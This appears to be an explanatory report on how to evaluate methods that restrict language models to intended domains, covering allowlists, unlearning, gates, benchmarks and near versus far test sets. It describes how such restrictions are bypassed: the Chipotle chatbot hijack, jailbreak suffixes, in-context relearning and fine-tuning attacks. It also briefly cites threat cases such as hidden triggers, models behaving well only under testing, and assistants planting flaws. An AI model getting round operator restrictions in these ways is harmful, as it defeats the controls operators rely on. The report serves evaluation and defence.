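# Evaluating methods that restrict a model's capabilities to intended domains

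## What does it mean to restrict a model to intended domains?

Developers train large language models on so much text that one model can translate, write software, explain a medical test and compose a poem. A business that builds a product on such a model often wants only one of these abilities. Restricting a model to an intended domain means changing the model, or the software around it, so that it serves the purpose its operator chose and will not, or cannot, serve others. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) call this task "scoping" in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. Much of the difficulty of measuring whether a restriction has worked comes from this definition.

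The restaurant chain Chipotle has a chatbot, Pepper, that takes orders. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that in March 2026 developers found Pepper would also answer programming questions and write new Python code. One developer worked out the protocol behind the chat window. Another then connected Pepper to an open-source coding tool, so that anyone could program with it for free, and published instructions for doing the same to other companies' bots. Chipotle soon fixed the problem. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus had a similar weakness that month, which CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported had not been fixed.

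A shop's bot can have an ability like coding without the shop adding it. Amazon says its shopping assistant Rufus (since renamed Alexa for Shopping) uses general models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, alongside a custom model that uses the product catalogue. The ability to code comes with the general model, which the operator needs because customers phrase their questions in many different ways.

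Operators have several reasons to mind off-topic replies. One is money, since they pay for every reply. CX Foundation thought Chipotle had risked significant sums, while a law professor told Gizmodo that the company's costs were not meaningfully affected. Neither gave a figure. Another reason, better documented, is embarrassment. The Information reported that Sierra, which supplies the chatbot on Gap's website, apologized to Gap after a user got the bot to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. The same reporters asked the chatbot of Glean, a search company, how much vodka to buy for a party of about twenty, and it recommended two or three bottles. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) adds a legal reason: an operator may have to validate its system, which is hard, perhaps impossible, if the system will respond on any subject.

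The vodka answer is fine in itself, and a general assistant could properly give it. In this respect, restriction differs from ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse a small set of dangerous requests and answer everything else. Yunis and colleagues point out that in scoping, the set of requests to refuse is far larger than the set to accept, and most of the requests to refuse are harmless.

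### Allowlists and blocklists

A restriction can be a blocklist, which blocks named domains, or an allowlist, which blocks everything outside the intended domain. Keeping a general assistant from helping with biological weapons calls for a blocklist, while keeping Pepper on the topic of burritos calls for an allowlist. *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023) calls these "active" and "passive" scoping, respectively.

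Delcourt, Baek and colleagues base their case for allowlists on information security, where good practice is to deny access by default and then grant it narrowly. They argue that people do not agree on a full list of unacceptable uses, so whoever writes a blocklist will always be adding to it after the fact. The operator's own purpose is a better basis for restrictions, because the operator at least knows what that purpose is.

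This is a strong reason to build allowlists, but it also makes them harder to test. Let *Q* be the set of all possible requests and *D* the relevant ones. Yunis and colleagues define a scoped model as a function that returns a proper answer to any request in *D* and a special rejection symbol for any request in *Q* \ *D*, the set of all other requests. Because this outside domain is defined only by what it excludes, it contains poetry, physics, tax law, requests in languages the tester cannot read, and kinds of task that nobody has thought of yet. Someone testing a blocklist on biological weapons can write questions about biological weapons and argue about whether they cover the subject. An allowlist gives the tester no such subject to cover, so any test set is a small sample from an unbounded set, and no one can say what a representative sample would look like.

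Emde and colleagues face the same problem, although they define the domain over a model's outputs rather than users' requests. They divide all possible texts into those inside the domain and those outside it, then pick a "forbidden" set from the outside texts so that meaningless strings don't count as failures. They still cannot enumerate the forbidden set, so they use a finite dataset to stand in for it. The choice between requests and outputs affects which responses count as failures. If a health chatbot responds to a question about taxes with advice on sleep, it fails under the request-based definition because it should have refused, but it does not fail under the output-based one.

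The lack of a clear boundary is a problem for training too. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) surveys methods, mostly for image classifiers, that keep a model accurate on one kind of image and make it fail on others. Some of these methods assume that the developer knows which images the model should fail on. Others assume only the intended images, as with an allowlist, but they create substitutes for the rest by blurring or restyling the intended images, or by generating fakes with a second network, and treat these as the domain to block. Yunis and colleagues likewise train on a sample of requests to refuse, 2,048 of them in the standard set-up. So a method described as an allowlist often trains on a blocklist and relies on the model to generalize to everything else. To test whether it does, evaluators separate outside categories that supplied training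 examples (seen) from those that did not (unseen).

### Declining and being unable

A restricted model can fail to help with an outside request because it declines or because it lacks the ability, and the two may look the same to the user. Emde and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imagined health chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud, but supplies a five-point plan when the same request ends with a short string of odd symbols. The chatbot had the ability all along, and the symbols stopped it from refusing. Researchers call this kind of input a jailbreak. Jailbreaking is one form of elicitation, the wider effort to bring out abilities that a model has but does not show by default. Elicitation can also involve further training, but it cannot bring out an ability that the model truly lacks.

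For a shop, a model that declines outside questions is mostly good enough, and in one respect it is better than a model that lacks the knowledge to answer them. A model that has lost its medical knowledge but still tries to answer medical questions may answer badly, which is worse than a polite refusal. Delcourt and colleagues considered a technique that would limit outside abilities without teaching any particular behavior, and they note that a developer would have to combine it with something else to make the model refuse.

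The case for inability comes from safety research. scasper argues that an advanced system in a high-stakes setting should know only what its application requires. Developers can train a model to refuse misuses they think of, but they can't do the same for a trigger hidden in the training data, a model that behaves well only while being tested, or a misuse no one has thought of. Many of these failures would draw on abilities the application never needed, so removing those abilities blocks the failures even if no one foresaw them. This argument favors allowlists in particular, because a blocklist removes only what its author thought to include.

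The argument for restricting a model to its intended domains does not cover failures that use the intended ability itself. For example, a coding assistant needs no skill beyond coding to plant flaws in its users' programs. The argument is also weaker for broad applications, and scasper grants that many useful systems will have to be broad. Abilities can also overlap. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that a model from which developers have removed particular routes of chemical synthesis may reconstruct them by recombining harmless chemistry that it kept. Restriction still seems worth testing for narrow applications in dangerous settings, but an evaluator has to show that the model has lost an ability, and a refusal is not enough to show that.

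### Where the methods act

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast body of text by adjusting its weights, the billions of internal numbers it uses to make predictions. Nearly all of its knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning then trains the model much more briefly on selected examples, such as examples of following instructions. When the finished model runs, it uses its weights to turn the input text into successive layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and computes the next token from them.

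A restriction method can intervene at any of these points. The easiest methods use only instructions. The operator writes a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's text. Yunis and colleagues used one that told the model to answer only requests about a named task and to respond to all others with "I cannot answer that." But the user's text reaches the model through the same channel and can conflict with the prompt. A gate is a separate check, placed before or after the model, that blocks any request or reply that seems to fall outside the domain. An industry analyst quoted by CX Foundation recommends something similar, advising companies to enforce scope "at the product level, not just in the prompt".

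Fine-tuning changes the weights, typically by training on intended requests paired with good answers and outside requests paired with refusals. Other methods target the model's activations. Some shift them while the model runs, and others train the model so that outside requests produce activations from which it cannot continue sensibly. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, can also serve as a gate.

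Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) describes the goal as removing the influence of selected data while preserving general usefulness, and notes that knowledge that seems forgotten may only be hidden. Unlearning also requires access to the weights, which a company renting a model from someone else does not have.

The last option is to train only on chosen data, so that no capabilities need to be removed later. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes a blocklist version, in which researchers filtered material related to biological risks out of the pretraining text. A pure allowlist version would train on the intended domain alone, so the model would lack general competence. Emde and colleagues trained a small model from scratch only on Shakespeare, but they use it as part of a gate on a larger general model's replies,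 to judge how plausible each reply is as Shakespeare.

A test of a method can establish different things depending on where the method acts. A system prompt or a gate does not change the weights, so good results apply to the whole system as deployed, not to the model inside it. That may be enough for Pepper. Such results are close to worthless for a model whose weights anyone can download, because they can run it without the prompt or gate.

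### Scores and what they are compared with

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring them. WMDP-Bio, the benchmark EleutherAI used for biological risk, has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions. A model with no knowledge of the subject still scores at chance level, the result of guessing, which is 25% when each question has four options.

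The drop in a model's test score can understate a restriction's effect if the model scored near chance beforehand. Delcourt and colleagues used two small models from Meta's Llama 3.2 family and MMLU, a broad four-option benchmark of school and professional subjects. Before any restriction, the models scored 33% and 48% on science and technology questions, and about the same on other subjects. Guessing would score about 25%, so the weaker model was only about eight points above chance. Removing everything it knew about history would lower its history score by about that much, and a reader who saw only the size of the drop would think the restriction had little effect.

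A benchmark also loses its value if developers train the restriction on the test questions, because the model may then have learned little beyond those questions. Yunis and colleagues hold back at least a fifth of every dataset from training to guard against memorized questions. They also keep some whole categories, such as school mathematics problems, for testing only, because the held-back fifth can't test whether refusal extends to new kinds of request.

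### Words that change meaning between papers

These papers use the same words in opposite senses. Hong and colleagues use "target" for the domain where the model should fail, while Emde and colleagues use it for the domain where the model should work. scasper uses it in both senses within a single post.

The term "in-distribution" is even more confusing, because papers also use the abbreviation "OOD" in two senses. Suppose developers want a model only to judge the sentiment of reviews, so they train it to refuse requests for summaries. Yunis and colleagues call a new request for a summary "in-distribution", because such requests appeared in training, and reserve "OOD" (out-of-distribution) for kinds of request that did not. Emde and colleagues use "OOD" to mean "out-of-domain", which would include a request for a summary regardless of what was in the training data.

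| Term used below | Hong and colleagues | Emde and colleagues | Yunis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended domain | source domain | target domain | relevant or "accept" tasks |
| Outside domain | target domain | out-of-domain (OOD) | irrelevant or "reject" tasks |
| Seen outside categories | known target domain | no separate term | in-distribution (ID) reject |
| Unseen outside categories | unknown target domain | no separate term | out-of-distribution (OOD) reject |

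The rest of this report uses the terms in the left-hand column instead of the papers' own terms, such as "source", "target" and "OOD".

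## What counts as success?

To judge a restricted model, an evaluator has to measure how well it handles requests in the intended domain, how reliably it fails outside that domain, and what the restriction made worse compared with the unrestricted model. A bot that accepts every burrito order but gets half of them wrong has not succeeded, because handling intended requests well means both accepting them and answering them properly.

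Yunis and colleagues put this formally. They start from a set of tasks the model should accept and a set it should reject. Let *x*ₐ be a request drawn from the accepted tasks and *x*ᵣ a request drawn from the rejected ones. The model is a function *f* that turns a request into a reply, using weights θ. The restriction is a change Δ to those weights, so the restricted model's reply to a request *x* is *f*(*x*; θ + Δ). A classifier *g* reads a reply and returns 1 if it is a refusal and 0 if it is not. A scoring function *h* looks at a request and its reply together and returns a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. With E standing for the average over requests, the developer wants a Δ that will

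- minimize E[*g*(*f*(*x*ₐ; θ + Δ))], the refusal rate inside the intended domain;
- maximize E[*g*(*f*(*x*ᵣ; θ + Δ))], the refusal rate outside it;
- maximize E[*h*(*x*ₐ, *f*(*x*ₐ; θ + Δ))], the quality of the replies to intended requests.

If a model refuses 180 of 200 requests outside the domain, the average of *g* over them is 0.9. The ideal average is 0 inside the domain and 1 outside it. Yunis and colleagues label the refusal rate inside the domain "Accept" in their results, so a low number is good. The acceptance rate is one minus that number.

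The notation fits some methods better than others. A system prompt or a gate doesn't change the weights, so Δ is zero, but an evaluator can still measure the same three averages for the whole system. Unlearning fits less well because *g* detects only refusals. A model that has unlearned chemistry and guesses at chemistry questions counts as accepting them, even though the unlearning worked. For such methods, the evaluator needs to measure outside degradation, the drop in the model's score on outside tasks, instead of the refusal rate.

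The formula for quality also has no baseline. A score of 0.8 is excellent if the original model scored 0.8 but poor if it scored 0.95. The original model can be a misleading baseline, though, because fine-tuning a model to refuse often includes training it on correct answers to intended requests, as Yunis and colleagues do. The restricted model may then beat the original on intended requests even if learning to refuse did some harm. A fairer comparison is with a model fine-tuned on the same intended examples and no refusals. Restricting a model can also add computing time, for example when a probe checks each request.

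### Meeting one goal trivially

A model can do perfectly on part of the evaluation and still be useless as a restricted model. For example, a model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate outside its domain, while an unmodified model accepts every intended request, answers as well as before, and adds no overhead.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods for making a Llama 3 model forget hazardous biology. The original model answered 70% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. A method called Gradient Difference cut this to 25%, which is chance level, but it also badly damaged the model's general performance. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test that uses long written answers, fell from 0.78 to 0.13, and it often struggled to produce fluent text. Another method, representation rerouting,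 cut the biology score to 26% and kept an MT-Bench score of 0.76. The paper also reports a combined score that subtracts the loss in general performance from the loss in biology performance. The original model scores 0, Gradient Difference 0.17 and representation rerouting 0.96.

Gates show the same problem in a milder form. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tests models that decide whether a request is in scope. Kev-9B let through only 1.5% of out-of-scope requests, but it accepted only 61% of in-scope requests. A hosted model accepted 92% of in-scope requests and let through 31% of out-of-scope ones. An operator who looked only at how many out-of-scope requests got through would choose Kev-9B and turn away nearly four in ten legitimate requests. Giving the hosted model an explicit "out of scope" option improved the trade-off.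 It then let through 19.5% of out-of-scope requests and still accepted 92.5% of in-scope ones.

### Four claims of increasing strength

All three of Yunis and colleagues' goals are averages, so they describe how a model treats typical requests. Someone trying to get around a restriction is not typical. They can search for the one request that works, and if they have the weights they can change the model as well. A developer who reports that a restriction "works" could therefore be making any of these claims:

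1. The model does not answer outside requests.
2. Nobody can prompt it into answering them.
3. It cannot answer them even after modest further training.
4. It never had the ability.

An evaluator can estimate how well the first claim holds from a sample of requests. The second and third are harder to support because a single untried attack could refute them, however many others have failed. EleutherAI acknowledges that its own attacks give only a lower bound on the worst possible behavior.

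The third claim also means little unless it defines "modest". Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make this difficult. The number of training steps is a poor measure of that difficulty, since thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. EleutherAI suspects that the bottleneck is good training data, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. To be useful, the third claim would need to state what data, computing power and skill the attacker had.

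The fourth claim is about a model's history, so the main evidence for it is the training record. That evidence is incomplete because filters miss documents and unsafe abilities might emerge from harmless training data, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question. So even a developer who filtered carefully has to test the model.

The claims are ordered by how completely the model lacks the ability, not by how well it behaves. For example, a model that never learned a subject but still tries to answer questions about it meets the fourth claim but not the first.

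### Casper's eight requirements

In 2023 the researcher Stephen Casper (scasper) listed eight things a restricted model should achieve, using the example of a model that should be no help to a bioterrorist. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Casper, reports a closely related set of tests on a single model. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had made that model by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model to forget the world of Harry Potter. They measured success by "Familiarity", GPT-4's rating of how well the model continued Harry Potter passages, and the rating fell by 77%.

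The most basic requirement is *effectiveness in ordinary circumstances*, which tests the first claim. The bioterrorism model should fail a plain exam on making new pathogens. Even this result can depend on the form of the exam. When Lynch and colleagues asked short trivia questions about Harry Potter, the model that had supposedly forgotten the books did better than the original. They suspect that the Familiarity metric overstated the method's effectiveness, because a high rating requires words specific to the books and the training had taught the model to avoid them.

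*Effectiveness in novel circumstances* extends the first claim to unusual requests, such as the same exam in a language with little training data. Lynch and colleagues translated their prompts into Spanish and Russian and found that the forgetting persisted. But the original model also did much worse in those languages, so there was less knowledge to find.

*Robustness to attacks* tests the second claim. Lynch and colleagues tried only two jailbreak prompts, which raised Familiarity modestly. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses a varied set of jailbreaks and reports the highest accuracy that any of them reaches. This maximum is the right measure because an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works.

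*Robustness to fine-tuning* tests the third claim. Casper mentions training the model to be helpful no matter what and training it on a little material from the forbidden subject. They need separate tests, because passing one is weak evidence about the other. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that methods that push a model away from its original answers generally hold up better against retraining on the forgotten subject, while methods that scramble its activations hold up better against training on something else.

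*Robustness to in-context relearning* concerns what the model can do with material placed in the prompt. It belongs with the second claim because the weights don't change, but a model can fail in two different ways. Lynch and colleagues gave their model the opening lines of the first Harry Potter book, or a summary, and its Familiarity rose. The prompt didn't contain the knowledge being tested, so the model must already have had it. EleutherAI instead gave its models passages that contained the answers. The models trained on filtered data had little of this knowledge themselves, but they did well because they could find the answers in the passages. So a model can satisfy the fourth claim and still give a dangerous answer to someone who supplies the right paper. Casper thinks that merely retrieving facts from the supplied text is probably acceptable and that the worry is a model that can do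 something new with them.

*Resistance to extraction from the model's internals* bears on the third and fourth claims. It would be a bad sign if a probe on the model's activations could predict whether a described recipe for a pathogen would succeed. Lynch and colleagues found that probes could identify the right answers to easy Harry Potter questions as accurately in the altered model as in the original. This makes it unlikely that the knowledge is gone, though it doesn't show that a user could get the answers by chatting.

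*Beating simple baselines* tests whether a method justifies its extra effort. The usual baseline is an ordinary model instructed to pretend it doesn't know the subject. The Harry Potter model passed this test. The instruction lowered the original model's Familiarity, but the Harry Potter model's was lower still. Casper calls beating this baseline a low bar.

*Avoiding side effects* concerns quality inside the domain and cost, not the strength of the claim. A model restricted from helping with bioterrorism should still pass a high-school biology exam. Eldan and Russinovich made a model forget Harry Potter and found little damage to its general knowledge, but Lynch and colleagues tested topics closer to the forgotten subject and found losses on English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. Such damage is easy to miss with a broad benchmark, so *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*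 adds questions near the boundary of the forgotten domain.

The Harry Potter model passed some of these tests and failed others, so a developer could have made it look good by choosing only the tests it passed. That model and Casper's running example are both blocklist restrictions. To test an allowlist restriction, an evaluator has to pick some subjects outside the list and run the tests on each. The results for chemistry may not carry over to tax law.

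### Matching the claim to the deployment

For a shop's chatbot, the first claim matters most, provided it holds for kinds of request the developer did not train on. The second matters only up to a point, because someone who has to spend an afternoon tricking Pepper into writing Python would do better to use a general assistant. But if one person publishes a trick that works for everyone, as happened with Pepper, others can use it without that effort, so an evaluator should look especially for reusable attacks. The operator can fix a hole after finding it, and the damage in the meantime is limited, so it would be a mistake to demand the third or fourth claim here if that made service to customers worse.

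A hosted model with a dangerous ability is different, because one good answer to the wrong person may be enough to cause harm. The developer should be able to defend the second claim for the whole system, including any filters and monitoring around the model. The third claim is also worth testing, even though users cannot change the weights. Nobody can try every prompt, but Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks tended to succeed on the same models as prompt attacks and usually recovered more. A model that holds up under fine-tuning is therefore more likely to withstand prompts that no one has tried. If the host lets customers fine-tune the model, the third claim becomes a requirement. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* also raises the risk of giving customers fine-tuning access.

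Once the weights are public, the first two claims offer very little assurance. Users can remove any prompt or gate and train away the refusals, and the developer can't see this happen or recall the copies. The developer needs the third claim, with a stated attacker budget, and preferably the fourth. Who does the testing also matters, because outside testers tend to break these defenses much sooner than the designers report. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported deliberately harmful fine-tuning tests before release. Even if the fourth claim holds, users can still give the model documents on the restricted subject. EleutherAI argues that the model probably adds little in that case, since a person who can find the right paper can also read it. This argument seems less convincing when the person lacks the training to understand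 the paper.

### Using the least capability that will do

Another way to define success comes from computer security. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that programs and users should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to language models, treating privilege as the amount of internal computation a model may use on a request, which the operator can turn up or down.

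Let *p*(*x*) be the privilege that the system grants for request *x*, and let *r*(*x*, *y*) be a score from 0 to 1 for the reply *y*. The operator fixes a required level of usefulness, *u*₀. The system should then choose *p* so as to

minimize E[*p*(*x*)] subject to E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] ≥ *u*₀.

Suppose an operator needs 90% accuracy. One setting gives 91% and a more permissive one gives 97%, and the model refuses every request outside the intended domain under both. The second setting is better under Yunis and colleagues' goals, which reward any gain in quality. The first is better under the least-privilege objective, because the operator doesn't need the extra six points.

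A bigger difference is that the least-privilege objective doesn't include a set of outside requests that the model should fail. This is attractive for an allowlist, since no one can properly sample everything outside the intended domain. But a low average privilege doesn't show which abilities the model has lost. If lowering the privilege setting weakened every ability equally, Pepper would get worse at answering questions about burritos as fast as it got worse at writing Python. Rauba and colleagues therefore also require that privilege affect different tasks differently, and to check this, the evaluator still has to test outside tasks.

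There may also be a limit to how little a system can retain beyond its task and still be useful. Stadler and colleagues study services that receive a compressed representation of a user's data, such as features of a photograph, for a single task. They prove that if the data never fully determine the right label, any representation that is useful for the task beyond some level γ must leak more than γ about at least one other attribute, beyond what the label itself reveals. Perfect least privilege is possible when the data fully determine the label. The theorem is about information in representations, so it does not show that a language model must keep any particular ability outside its domain, but it does make "nothing beyond the task" look like an unrealistic standard.

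Least privilege, as Rauba and colleagues define it, suits a model's host, who can give different users different settings and change them at any time. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that users may recover suppressed abilities through clever prompting or fine-tuning. Least privilege offers no protection for publicly released weights, because anyone who downloads the full model can turn the setting back up to its maximum.

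## Which requests outside the domain should be tested?

Requests outside the domain have no given probabilities, so an evaluator must choose how likely each kind should be before drawing a random sample. Treating every possible text as equally likely would produce almost pure gibberish, because coherent language is a tiny part of all possible strings of characters, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. Even when sampling only coherent requests, the evaluator must decide whether to count tax law as one subject or fifty, and how much Hindi to include. The measured refusal rate therefore holds only for the mixture the evaluator chose.

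*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU as a stand-in for requests outside the domain. It instructed each of 20 open-weight models to act as 21 different narrow assistants, then asked 3,351 questions, leaving out subjects such as moral disputes where the answers are matters of opinion. However, few people would type a multiple-choice exam question into a scheduling bot.

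*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends testing with out-of-domain data that represent what the model could encounter in use. For a shop's model, that means customers' real messages, which developers rarely have before launch. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, therefore had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user requests, including very short, very long and multilingual ones. They warn that real use may differ significantly from this generated data.

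No single set of requests is enough, so it makes sense to build several and report the refusal rate for each separately. An average across sets depends on how many requests come from each. For example, if a model refuses 99% of trivia questions and 60% of requests that resemble intended ones, its average refusal rate is about 95% when trivia makes up nine-tenths of the test and just under 80% when it makes up half.

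### Seen and unseen categories

A model can refuse the kinds of request it was trained to refuse far more reliably than kinds it never saw in training. In one experiment, Yunis and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to accept six kinds of task, including summarization and sentiment analysis, and to refuse two others, program execution and school mathematics. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused 95% of new requests of the two kinds it was trained to refuse, but only 28% of requests of unseen kinds. The unseen kinds were question answering and a mixed set of general instructions, such as writing a recipe.

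A developer who tested only new examples of the kinds of request seen in training would have reported 95%. For an allowlist, the 28% on unseen kinds matters more, because training will not cover most kinds of outside request. More varied refusal examples can narrow the gap, but developers still need to test for it.

If a developer finds that the model answers recipe requests and adds some to the training set, a better score on recipes no longer shows that refusal generalizes to categories absent from training. The evaluator therefore needs at least one category that the developer has not looked at.

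### Near and far requests

The training data determines which categories are seen, and the intended domain determines which are near. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues call outside text "near" if it differs from the intended text only in meaning, and "far" if its style or source differs too. Far tests are easy to make because any unrelated dataset will work. A simple way to make a near test is to treat some classes in a single dataset as outside the domain.

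The same request can be near one system's domain and far from another's. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a widely used test with 22,500 short requests covering 150 intents (things a user wants done, such as transferring money) and 1,200 requests in the same style that fit none of them. Many of those 1,200 are near a general assistant's domain. But when *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) checked 100 of them against a bank's assistant, only four concerned banking and none concerned credit cards.

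To create near requests for the bank, the researchers treated five of its 15 intents, such as freezing an account, as unsupported. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, had five training examples for each remaining intent. It caught 97% of the far requests and 78% of the near ones, and its accuracy on intended requests was 84% in both cases. Shared keywords did not explain most of the confusion, which largely persisted in a fully trained version after the researchers masked the most common shared words.

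Failures on requests close to the domain can also matter more to the operator. A bank's customers will ask about frozen accounts far more often than they ask for Python code, and a bot that mishandles questions about frozen accounts may give them a wrong answer about their money.

The hardest requests to refuse are close to the intended domain but of a kind absent from training. Yunis and colleagues tried to restrict a model to one summarization task, such as summarizing news, and have it refuse other summarization requests. Every trained method did well when the training refusals included other kinds of summarization. Without those examples, some methods, including plain fine-tuning, no longer did well.

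A near test also needs intended requests that resemble the outside ones. For example, an outside request to freeze an account could be paired with an intended question about why an account is blocked. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classifiers, measured rejection only on outside documents, so it could not show whether a prompt with fuller definitions helped the models recognize such documents or just made them more likely to reject any document.

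### Mixed requests and other languages

Some requests are partly inside the domain. A customer might order a burrito and, in the same message, ask for a Python function to split the bill. A model that refuses the whole message fails to take the order, and one that answers all of it breaks the restriction. The evaluator should decide on the right response beforehand (here, take the order and decline the code) and score the two parts separately. Lei and colleagues also test disguised requests, which differ in that all of their content is outside the domain and only the wording looks intended.

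Translating a question can greatly change how often a model refuses it. Lei and colleagues asked questions outside the intended domain in English, Chinese and Hindi. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 refused 94% of them in English, 50% in Chinese and 63% in Hindi. The largest Qwen 3 model refused about 99% in every language. The refusal rate of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model was just as consistent across languages, but the model accepted 73% of intended requests in English and only 49% in Hindi. An evaluator who translated only the out-of-domain questions would have missed that drop.

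### Domains with no agreed edge

All of these tests assume that someone can tell which requests are outside the domain. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) describe Mini-Enedina, a model with a very narrow purpose. It analyzes power-transmission shafts using a theory of how beams bend. It has 37.5 million parameters, and they trained it from scratch on 60,000 computer-generated problems about these shafts. Even so, they ask where beam analysis ends and general structural mechanics begins, and how the model should treat requests that partly overlap its domain. The training problems are in Portuguese, so it is also unclear whether an English question about a shaft falls within the intended domain.

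The designers tested the model with questions about history, literature and general physics, which are far from its intended domain of beam analysis. They report that it produced repetitive, incoherent text, but not how many questions they asked. Questions about plates, shells or nonlinear materials would have been more informative, since these topics are close to beam analysis and the designers explicitly exclude them.

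The operator has to decide where the domain ends, preferably in writing and before anyone sees the model's replies. Chua and colleagues define "off-topic" relative to the system prompt, so the same request can be on topic for one bot and off topic for another. They add that the term loses meaning if the prompt is as open as "Chat about anything".

People who know the domain should then label each request independently. Larson and colleagues found that only about 69% of the requests they had collected as outside the domain were actually outside it, and sorting them required expert knowledge of all 150 intents. Without that sorting, a perfect gate would have appeared to wrongly accept nearly a third of the outside requests.

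Labelers will still disagree about some requests. Lei and colleagues had three annotators check every intended question and kept only those on which all three agreed. This gives clean labels, but the acceptance rates then describe only the clear cases. It would be better to keep the disputed requests as a separate group, report how many there are, and show how the results change with their classification. Suppose the labelers agree that 160 requests are outside the domain and split on 40 more, and the model refuses 152 of the first group and 20 of the second. Its refusal rate is 95% on the agreed requests and 86% if all the disputed ones count as outside. If they count as intended, the rate stays at 95%, but the model has wrongly refused 20 requests.

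### A gate that needed both near and far tests

A study from May 2026 shows what an evaluator can miss by running only one kind of test. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built a gate that judges a request by how a language model processes it internally. They used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, left the weights unchanged, and trained the gate on intended-domain text alone. It works as follows:

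1. The model reads the request. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder (a separate network trained to describe activations using a few items from a long list) converts the activations into about 16,000 features, most of them inactive. Many features match something a person can name, such as business acquisitions.
2. The gate averages each feature over the tokens of the request, drops features that are common in all kinds of text, and keeps the 10 strongest in each layer.
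3. In training, the gate counts how often feature *i* in one layer occurs together with feature *j* in the next. From these counts it estimates a transition probability, *p*(*j* | *i*) = (*C*(*i*, *j*) + α) / (*N*(*i*) + α*D*). Here *C*(*i*, *j*) is the count for the pair, *N*(*i*) is the total for all pairs that start with *i*, and *D* is the number of features. The small constant α keeps a pair that never occurred from getting a probability of zero.
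4. For a new request, the gate takes the 100 pairs between one layer's 10 features and the next layer's 10, and averages −log *p* over them. The average of this figure across layers is the anomaly score. A pair with probability 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, while one with probability 0.0001 adds 9.2, so unfamiliar transitions raise the score. The operator blocks requests that score above some threshold.

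Shaheen and Mendelson compared the gate with the likelihood-ratio method that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues studied. That method fine-tunes a copy of the model on text from the intended domain, then divides the probability of a request *x* under the original weights θ by its probability under the fine-tuned weights θ′: *S*(*x*) = *p*(*x*; θ) / *p*(*x*; θ′). Fine-tuning makes text from the intended domain more probable, so a high ratio suggests that the request is outside the domain.

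Evaluations report two main measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen outside request gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen intended one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of intended requests the gate blocks when its threshold is set to catch 95% of outside requests, which is closer to what an operator would notice. Some papers use the same name for the reverse measure. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) defines it as the share of outside inputs that get through when the system accepts 95% of intended ones.

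The table gives results for the smaller Gemma model. In the far tests, the intended domain was posts from online discussion groups. In the near tests, the intended and outside requests came from the same dataset. The AG News figures are averages over four runs, each with a different news section as the intended domain.

| Outside requests | Kind | AUROC, gate | AUROC, likelihood ratio | Intended blocked, gate | Intended blocked, likelihood ratio |
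|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | far | 0.978 | 0.999 | 11% | 0.3% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | far | 0.970 | 0.999 | 20% | 0.3% |
| RTE (sentence pairs) | far | 0.985 | 0.999 | 3% | 0.2% |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | far | 0.917 | 0.998 | 62% | 0.7% |
| AG News (other news sections) | near | 0.92 | 0.77 | 36% | 73% |
| ROSTD (assistant commands) | near | 0.953 | 0.973 | 18% | 17% |
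| SNIPS (assistant commands) | near | 0.970 | 0.975 | 15% | 15% |
| CLINC150 | near | 0.739 | 0.866 | 83% | 56% |

An operator who ran only the far tests would choose the likelihood ratio, which blocked less than 1% of intended posts. But on AG News, it blocked almost three-quarters of intended articles, about twice as many as the gate did.

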